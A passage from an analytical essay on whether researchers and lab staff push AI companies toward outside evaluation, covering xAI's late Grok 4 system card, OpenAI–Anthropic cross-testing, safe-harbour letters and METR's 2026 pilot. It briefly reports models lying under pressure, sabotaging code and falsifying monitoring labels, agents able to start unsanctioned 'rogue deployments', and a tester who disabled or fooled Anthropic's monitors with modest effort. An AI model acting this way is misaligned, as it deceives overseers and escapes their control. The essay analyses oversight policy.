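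An anonymous survey should reduce this fear, but only if people trust it. AIWI has to check that respondents work at a lab, and a nervous employee may not want to prove that to a group that campaigns on whistleblowing. The Information reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter while AIWI was campaigning for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. Staff who knew about the letter might be even more cautious.

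Anonymity is harder to protect in small teams, where a job title and length of service may be enough to identify someone. Schuett and colleagues therefore collected names in a separate form and withheld all written answers and personal details. This protected respondents, but it also prevents anyone else from checking how lab employees' answers differed between companies.

It is unclear whether easy agreement or fear of speaking openly distorts the evidence more. Easy agreement is probably the larger problem in surveys of hand-picked experts, who risk little by supporting audits in principle. Fear probably matters more for petitions that challenge an employer, and for any question put to OpenAI staff since the company dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026.

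### A survey that would settle the matter

A better survey would require several labs to give complete staff lists to an independent polling organisation. The organisation would survey a random sample, including engineers and sales staff as well as safety researchers, and publish the response rate for each group. The labs should never see individual answers.

The questions would need to describe a particular kind of scrutiny. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*). Using the same wording with lab staff would be a good start and would allow a comparison with the public. Staff could also be asked whether evaluators should read internal messages, interview employees freely and publish findings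 the company dislikes.

Surveys should also make respondents choose between realistic alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%. Those two options leave out voluntary measures. The institute also campaigns on AI policy. A survey of lab staff could ask them to choose between a yearly audit required by law, evaluators whom the company invites and can dismiss, and no outside evaluation.

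The pollsters could measure how much employees care about audits by randomly varying the sacrifice described in the question. They might ask one person whether she would support an audit that delayed the next model by a week, and another about a two-month delay or a 5% cut in new share grants. If support fell from 90% to 85% as the sacrifice grew, managers would have reason to take it seriously, but a fall to 20% would make the enthusiasm in earlier surveys much less meaningful.

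The most sensitive question is whether someone would leave a lab over outside evaluation. Pollsters can ask this without learning any individual's answer by using a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked at more than one lab", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I would leave a lab that refused outside evaluation". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference implies that about 30% of employees say they would leave.

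Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. A thousand respondents would be more than a fifth of OpenAI's staff, so the survey would probably have to combine several labs.

Even people who answer honestly may not know what they would do with a mortgage and unvested shares to consider. The pollsters could therefore repeat the survey every year and report, without identifying anyone, how many people in each group had since left. If a lab restricted its evaluators and the people who had said they would leave mostly stayed, its managers would learn that they could safely ignore the next survey.

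## Does criticism from rival labs' researchers improve safety disclosure?

Public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped push xAI to publish its first system card in August 2025. (A system card, which some labs call a model card, describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) There is little evidence that such criticism has led any lab to let in independent evaluators. Rivals have revealed more by testing each other's models than by criticising them, and lab staff tended to favour such testing in the 2023 expert survey.

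### Grok 4 arrives without a system card

xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. That same week, an earlier version of its chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained, as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, that there was no system card and no information about tests for dangerous abilities. Barak also couldn't tell whether xAI had done any safety training, and he thought Grok's "companion mode" encouraged emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether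 it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

| What Barak and Marks found missing | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| A system card | Seven pages and a list of references |
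| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Scores for biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion |
| Evidence of testing before release | No dates; results for the versions on sale in August |
| Assurance that xAI ran the tests properly | Short descriptions of the methods, but no outside review |
| Whether Grok 4 needed more safeguards | Filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons |
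| Emotional dependence on the companion | Nothing |

The card made some important test results public. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 answered at least 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for human experts. On a thousand questions that pressured it to lie, it lied 43% of the time. xAI still judged the overall risk to be low.

The card mentions outside testing only once. xAI reports that "third-party testing" found Grok 4 less capable than a human professional at carrying out a whole cyberattack. The card doesn't name the tester or describe the test, so readers can't judge the result or tell whether the testing came before or after the criticism.

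Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, provided a more informative outside check. In the model's listing, Microsoft warns customers that its own tests found Grok 4 "less aligned" than other models it offers in the same way, and more likely to produce harmful content. Microsoft had its own reason to run these tests, because it would share the blame if a customer's product went wrong.

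### What else pressed xAI to publish?

xAI's promise in Seoul doesn't explain the card's timing, because the company had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests. By August 2025 it was also dealing with the Hitler scandal. On 21 July a congressional task force called its failure to prevent hate speech "reckless" in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI may also have been preparing for European rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply that month, since it mentions customers in the EU in the card.

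The card's contents match the researchers' complaints more closely than the task force's. The card has no test for antisemitism and mostly covers weapons, hacking and deception. But system cards usually cover those three subjects, so the match is only moderate evidence that Barak and Marks influenced xAI.

xAI kept publishing model cards after August. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, states that the company tested the model before releasing it, whereas the August card had left unclear whether testing came before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November. California's law on frontier AI provides another reason for the later cards, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says that the company complies with it. But the law can't explain the August and September cards, which came out before Newsom signed it.

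xAI's critics were not satisfied. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk framework xAI published alongside its first card does very little to reduce risk. It also points out that a later xAI model missed the company's own threshold for honesty. Outsiders could find that failure only because xAI had published both the threshold and the score.

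### Google publishes late without much pressure from rivals

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public "preview" in late March 2025, also without a model card. Journalists quickly objected. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) set out the public commitments that critics thought Google had broken.

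Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" because it left out key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. He suspected that Google either hadn't finished its tests or was withholding the results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google denied breaking its promises.

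A longer report appeared in late June. It can't be credited to Bankston, because Google had already promised a detailed technical report in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The earlier complaints about the missing card may have encouraged that promise.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, asking Google to name every government agency and outside organisation that tests each model, and to give the dates of testing. They also asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, which would stop the company from delaying a report by calling a release a preview. Google had refused to confirm whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the letter, a spokesperson said that UK AISI had tested the model, as had others the company did not name, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google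 DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

The letter therefore prompted the disclosure of one fact about outside testing, though it didn't cause the testing. Researchers at rival labs seem to have played little part. Marks conceded in July that Google and OpenAI "have issues" with their safety reporting, but he was explaining why xAI was worse. Google still took about three weeks less than xAI to publish its first card after release, so a lab can respond to criticism without rivals joining in. The comparison is rough because Google was more used to publishing cards.

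Google published its later model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows that the company last updated the card for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the day it launched the model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests. They published the results on 27 August.

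OpenAI (2025) hid a password in a model's instructions, then tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters would spell it out. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 kept the password secret every time. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong.

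Anthropic found that o3 behaved best of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

The finding on GPT-4.1 is a strong argument for letting rivals test each other's models. In April, OpenAI had declined to publish a technical safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Anthropic later tested the model and publicly reported a weakness in it.

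The exercise had serious limits. Every model was already on the market, so the tests couldn't stop a bad release, and OpenAI ran its tests through the same kind of interface customers use. Each lab also relied on tests it had built for its own purposes. In one, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had written to expose failures in its own models, so it may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. The automatic grading also contained errors. Once OpenAI corrected for them in one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3.

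It is also unclear whether the results changed either company's models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched research priorities it already had. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, but did not credit any of them to Anthropic's tests.

Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped that joint testing would become a "regular practice", and Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to expand it, according to iAfrica. But Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude for competitive purposes. There appears to have been no second joint exercise, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists none up to July 2026.

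Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models on its own. In October 2025 it used more than 300,000 questions to compare how its own models and those of three other companies handled conflicts between values. That month it also released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other models, so people outside the labs can run similar tests. In July 2026 Anthropic described models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. It is not publicly known whether those developers changed their safeguards or system cards in response.

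### Rivals' complaints in 2026

Some companies criticised their rivals in 2026 without asking for better safety reports. On 28 September Uljan Sharka, the founder of the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety, calling it "a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation" (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). He has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and neither lab appears to have changed its reporting in response.

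xAI went further and used a model card to advertise against competitors. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence" and not to reserve some uses of the model as "uncompetitive". It names no other company, but the implied complaint is that rivals restrict their models too much. The same card covers mental health, a subject close to Barak's worry about emotional dependence. The evidence in it comes from public benchmarks and xAI's internal evaluations, so a fuller card still didn't amount to independent scrutiny.

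### Can a competitor be a fair critic?

Barak raised the main objection himself, writing that he "didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor". His employer has little bearing on his central complaint, because anyone could check whether xAI had published a card. A critic's employer matters more when outsiders can't check the claim. Marks, for example, wrote that other labs did at least something to assess safety before release and that "xAI does not". He couldn't know whether xAI had done any testing, only that it had published nothing, and Hendrycks denied the claim.

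Researchers may also criticise rivals more harshly than their own employers, who can fire them. Neither Barak nor Marks is known to have criticised his own company's reports in July 2025, three months after OpenAI had declined to write one for GPT-4.1. But Marks later sided against his employer by publicly backing Coxon. Critics outside the labs may have loyalties too. Hendrycks also directed the Center for AI Safety, which organised the November 2026 statement against Anthropic.

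The more serious worry is that a criticized lab will publish more documents without letting outsiders test its models. Suppose a researcher at a rival lab complains that the invented company Calder has published nothing about its new model. Calder could run ten public benchmarks and publish the scores within days, whereas giving outside evaluators access would take months and might delay its next release. It will probably choose the benchmarks, especially if the critic asked only for a document. In the posts that reporters quoted, Barak and Marks asked what xAI had tested, but neither asked it to let outsiders repeat the tests.

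Longer documents don't necessarily make models easier to judge. Campsie, Hall and wisdom point out in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026) that labs often test different things, and may use different versions or settings even when they report the same benchmark. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught a model to do well on alignment tests. Publishing still makes errors easier to find. xAI corrected its results on four tests five days after issuing its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), though it did not say who noticed the mistakes.

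Defenders of criticism between labs can reply that few other people can judge a system card's quality. A researcher who has tested whether a model can help with bioweapons knows which missing detail could hide a dangerous result. But noticing that a card is missing takes no such expertise, as journalists showed when they criticised Google. Some outsiders also read the cards closely. Mowshowitz (2026), for example, goes through one section by section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

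Rivals have a clearer advantage in running tests. They have large test collections of their own and staff who know how to use them, and Anthropic argues that no single team can explore every useful test, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Public attacks could make cooperation on testing harder. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote to ex-colleagues that the company's example may have little effect on other labs unless the labs trust and communicate with each other, as EconoTimes reports in *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*.

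An independent body could reduce the need for that trust by collecting tests from every lab, running them on all the labs' models and publishing the results. OpenAI suggested a smaller role for government testers such as UK AISI, which it thought could help standardise testing tools. An independent body with its own access to both companies' models could have repeated the 2025 exercise even after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access.

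## Do labs commission outside evaluation to keep researchers' respect?

Labs probably commission outside evaluation partly to keep researchers' respect, but this seems to be a minor reason. Labs rarely mention it, and Meta let evaluators examine its best internal model in early 2026 without much public pressure from its staff. Researchers may have more influence from inside the labs, because safety staff sometimes invite outside evaluators themselves.

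### What respect can do to an organisation

The standard definition of legitimacy comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman, who wrote in 1995 that an organisation has it when people generally assume that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms they share. So a lab can have legitimacy with one audience but not another. Suchman also distinguished between approving of an organisation because it serves your interests and approving because you think it is doing the right thing. A hospital may welcome outside evaluation of a model because it saves the hospital from running its own tests, while an alignment researcher may think that no company should assess its own work.

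In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become alike. Laws and powerful customers can force them to, managers who are unsure what to do copy successful rivals, and professionals carry shared ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. AI safety is a small profession in which people move easily between labs, governments and evaluators. For example, Mikita Balesni helped to found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR. If such people run the safety teams at several labs, those labs may adopt similar evaluations even if nobody threatens to resign.

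The claim that labs commission outside evaluation to keep researchers' respect assumes that labs need that respect, that the respect depends on outside evaluation, and that managers act on this connection. If any of these assumptions is false, labs must have some other reason for inviting evaluators.

The premise that labs want researchers' respect is partly true. Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies publish technical work partly to build a reputation that helps them recruit and raise money. But Google DeepMind embargoed some of its strategically important papers even though scientists value the freedom to publish, so a lab will give up some respect to protect its strategic interests. A lab also needs the good opinion of only the few hundred people who can train or test a frontier model. It could lose the respect of most computer science professors without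 losing any of those few hundred.

### The reasons labs give

In its November 2025 statement on external testing, OpenAI says it invites outsiders mainly to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots, increase transparency and build trust in its evaluations and safeguards. It adds that outside assessors protect it from "self-confirmation", the habit of finding what one expects. The statement doesn't mention recruitment or OpenAI's standing among scientists.

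OpenAI doesn't say whose trust it wants, though it could include researchers'. One of the contract excerpts it published lets assessors use their work for research and academic publication, as long as the use isn't commercial and OpenAI approves the text. Scientists care about publishing, so this term may have helped OpenAI attract good evaluators, but it is weak evidence that the company was trying to impress the rest of the field.

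Google gave a similar reason when it launched Gemini in December 2023, saying that outside experts would help it find blind spots in its own testing. Meta's 2025 safety framework says outside experts can help the company anticipate threats. Amodei's reason in September 2026 was that Anthropic still chose what to leave out of its own reports. Two months later, he came closest to the idea that labs commission outside evaluation to keep researchers' respect, when he claimed that recruits spread good practices between labs.

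Labs don't say they commission outside evaluation to keep researchers' respect, but that could be a motive anyway, since admitting that they invited evaluators to impress recruits would make the evaluation look insincere. Still, there is evidence for at least one of the reasons they do give. OpenAI changed its tests of gpt-oss after outside reviewers found gaps in them, so a lab can want evaluators for what they find.

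### A cheap request that labs mostly did not grant

If labs cared a great deal about researchers' respect, they would presumably grant requests that many researchers make and that are easy to grant. Researchers made such a request in March 2024, in an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues announced the letter in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney among the companies addressed. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

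Suppose a university researcher suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous chemical advice when asked in a rarely used language. To find out, she has to ask for the advice, which probably breaks the company's terms of service. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the developers whose terms often prohibited such research. The company could suspend her account or even sue her.

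A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly, while a technical one promises not to suspend their accounts for doing so. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have comparable protection from company policies and the US Justice Department.

A safe harbour is quite different from a commissioned evaluation because the researcher would choose her own question and the company would not select her. Several labs already ran programmes that gave selected researchers access, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the paper behind the letter, call these an inadequate substitute, arguing that the programmes represent too little of the research community, have too little funding and are not independent of corporate incentives.

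The campaign had one early success. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of their proposal, though they found the scope of the new protection ambiguous. This is fairly good evidence that researchers influenced a lab, because the change matched an unusual request and came soon after it, though it required very little of OpenAI.

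The signatories did not get most of what they wanted. Stanford HAI notes that company policies still do not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. In 2025 many of the same researchers published a sequel, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which repeated the call for legal protection. It also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing each report to every company it might affect. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours. They pointed out that a lab could publish its own testing permissions and promise not to retaliate without waiting for a law.

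Labs can fairly object that a criminal who extracts weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Software companies handle a similar problem by setting rules on what testers may do and how they must report it. An answer about a biological weapon may do more harm than a leaked password, so labs could reasonably exclude the most dangerous subjects. That would not justify refusing to protect testing on other subjects.

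The slow response to the letter counts against the idea that labs commission outside evaluation to keep researchers' respect. Over these two years, labs gave a few approved evaluators increasingly deep access, while hundreds of other researchers waited for much less access. Labs seem to care more about controlling who examines their models than about the goodwill of the wider field.

### Why did four labs join METR's pilot?

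METR's *Frontier Risk Report* allows a rare comparison of labs that accepted the same kind of scrutiny at the same time. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied confidential information on the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden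 a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But METR let any participant withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Readers therefore can't use the report to tell which lab was the most open.

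Staff pressure explains Meta's participation least well. Very few Meta employees publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024, and none is known to have signed the "right to warn" letter. Google's staff were somewhat more active. Yet Meta and Google gave METR the same broad kinds of access as OpenAI, whose staff had openly revolted two years earlier.

The link is doubtful even at OpenAI. OpenAI's experience in 2024 may have made it more willing to join the pilot, but it had started working with outside evaluators before its safety leaders resigned. The July petition and Jacob Coxon's resignation came months after the pilot, so they couldn't have influenced any of the four companies' decisions to take part.

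The best evidence that staff can bring in outsiders comes from Anthropic, where, according to METR, a staff member initiated METR's March test of the company's monitoring systems. The tester disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks current AI models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the attacker's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

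There is no sign that this Anthropic employee threatened anyone or organised a letter. The employee apparently thought that an outsider should test the company's defences, and managers agreed. That fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea of shared professional norms much better than it fits the idea that labs accept scrutiny to keep their staff. But the employee's reasons are not public, and a manager may have approved the visit simply because finding flaws in the monitors was useful.

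The four companies also shared reasons that had little to do with their staff. METR's offer of scrutiny carried little risk, since a company that disliked its private report could withdraw without embarrassment. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January, required large developers to describe how they used outside assessors. And once some leading labs had agreed, the others may not have wanted to be left out. xAI did not appear in the report, but METR hasn't said whether it invited xAI.

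### Do labs with little outside testing struggle to hire?

If researchers' respect depended heavily on outside evaluation, labs that allowed little of it should find it harder to hire and keep people. The table lists the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for risk assessment alongside the retention figures SignalFire published in 2025. Three of the six items behind each grade involve outsiders: independent review of the lab's tests, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

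| Lab | In METR's 2026 report | Grade for risk assessment | Recent hires retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ (highest score) | 67% |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | 78% |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 64% |
| xAI | No | D- | No comparable figure |

Meta fits the theory, since it had the lowest grade of the four labs with retention figures and kept the smallest share of its recruits. OpenAI doesn't fit, because it kept barely more of its recruits than Meta even though the institute ranked it first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and varied work with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind's recent hiring troubles don't fit either, because they continued after it had given METR access to its internal models.

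Four companies are too few to establish a pattern. The retention figures are more than a year older than the grades and cover engineers in general, most of whom may not know which evaluators their employer works with. Meta could also make up for a weak reputation with enormous pay offers. At most, the evidence shows that poor outside testing has not visibly stopped a rich company from hiring the people it most wants.

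A lab could still have trouble hiring safety researchers in particular. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but that could be because safety researchers refused to work there or because xAI hardly tried to hire them.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said that it used "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping, in February, its promise to pause unilaterally, and accused it of lobbying to weaken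 AI safety bills.

The signatories included AI safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers' own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks's advisory work for xAI gives Anthropic's defenders some grounds for suspicion, but it can hardly explain why so many other people signed.

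The statement doesn't appear to have changed Anthropic's conduct. The share sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion. By early December there was no public sign that Anthropic had restored its promise to pause or changed its lobbying. The Future of Life Institute had already urged the company in July to reverse its retreat on pausing.

This is a fairly weak test of researchers' influence, though. Anthropic had less than a day to respond before its shares began trading, and the signatories didn't ask it to do anything specific. Anthropic also doesn't depend on most of the signatories' work. The statement's website displays about 90 names, many of them philosophers, lawyers, mathematicians and campaigners, and none lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's managers might have reacted very differently if 90 of their own researchers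 had signed.

The statement is more useful as a test of whether respect depends on outside evaluation. Stephen Casper, the lead author of the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access, signed it. So did David Krueger, a founding research director of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Krueger had sat on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, whose combined grades ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. Both know a lot about outside evaluation, and they condemned the company that probably gave evaluators the deepest access in the industry at the time.

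Outside evaluation is therefore not enough to win researchers' respect. They may still expect it, since almost all the experts surveyed in 2023 wanted labs to commission audits. But the signatories did not mention evaluation. They questioned whether Anthropic should be racing to build self-improving AI, and letting METR monitor that work doesn't answer their objection.

The signatories agree with part of the respect theory. When they accuse Anthropic of courting employees with its safety image, they assume that the image attracts recruits. If they persuade enough candidates that the image is false, Anthropic might have to do more to convince people, or it might offer higher pay instead.

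### Law, customers and governments

Labs have several other motives that are easier to document. Brundage and colleagues list what developers can gain from rigorous audits: finding problems before they become expensive, winning the trust of businesses and government agencies, having evidence to show a court, and standing out in competition for contracts. Insurers may also offer better terms to companies that build on audited models. Recruitment is not on the list, even though the lead author spent years at OpenAI and presumably knows what its managers worry about. Liability matters more as families sue OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after its release. A lab that could lose a flagship product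 this way has a strong reason to show officials independent evidence of the product's safety, whether or not researchers care about outside evaluation.

### Is the evaluation for show?

Some critics think labs invite evaluators mainly to look responsible. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She was discussing the company's safety policy in general, but her charge could easily extend to its use of outside evaluators.

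In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt a practice because others expect it, then keep it separate from their actual work. A lab could do this by inviting evaluators each year and publishing their report without changing its release schedule. Researchers would get the evaluation they asked for, but the models would be no safer.

Several facts support the charge. Labs choose their evaluators, can end most of the arrangements and keep some control over the evidence that reaches the public. A reader commenting on METR's summary of its 2026 report concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Years earlier, METR had published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct a misunderstanding, explaining that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. If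 people hear "METR tested it" and imagine an inspection, they will trust the company more than the testing justifies.

But METR has published several unwelcome results, which an exercise purely for show would avoid. For example, it said that agents inside four of the world's leading AI companies could plausibly start running without permission. Evaluators also sometimes change what a lab does. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Neither example shows that a lab has delayed a release because of an evaluator, so the critics are right that evaluators have not changed the largest decisions.

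The terms of an outside evaluation can help show whom a lab is trying to satisfy. Most customers will never read an evaluator's contract, so a well-known name on a system card may be enough to reassure them. Researchers are much harder to satisfy because they will ask which version of the model the evaluator saw, what the lab removed from the report and whether it could have blocked publication. OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which included a company veto over publication, would have reassured customers more than researchers. METR's 2026 pilot, which included access to raw reasoning and no company veto over the public report, was closer to what researchers wanted.

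That change could mean that labs care more about expert opinion than they used to, but it could equally mean that evaluators have learned to negotiate better terms or that new laws have made labs more careful. The best test would be how labs respond when experts want something that customers, courts and governments don't ask for. The safe harbour for independent researchers comes close to such a case, and so far the labs have mostly not granted it.
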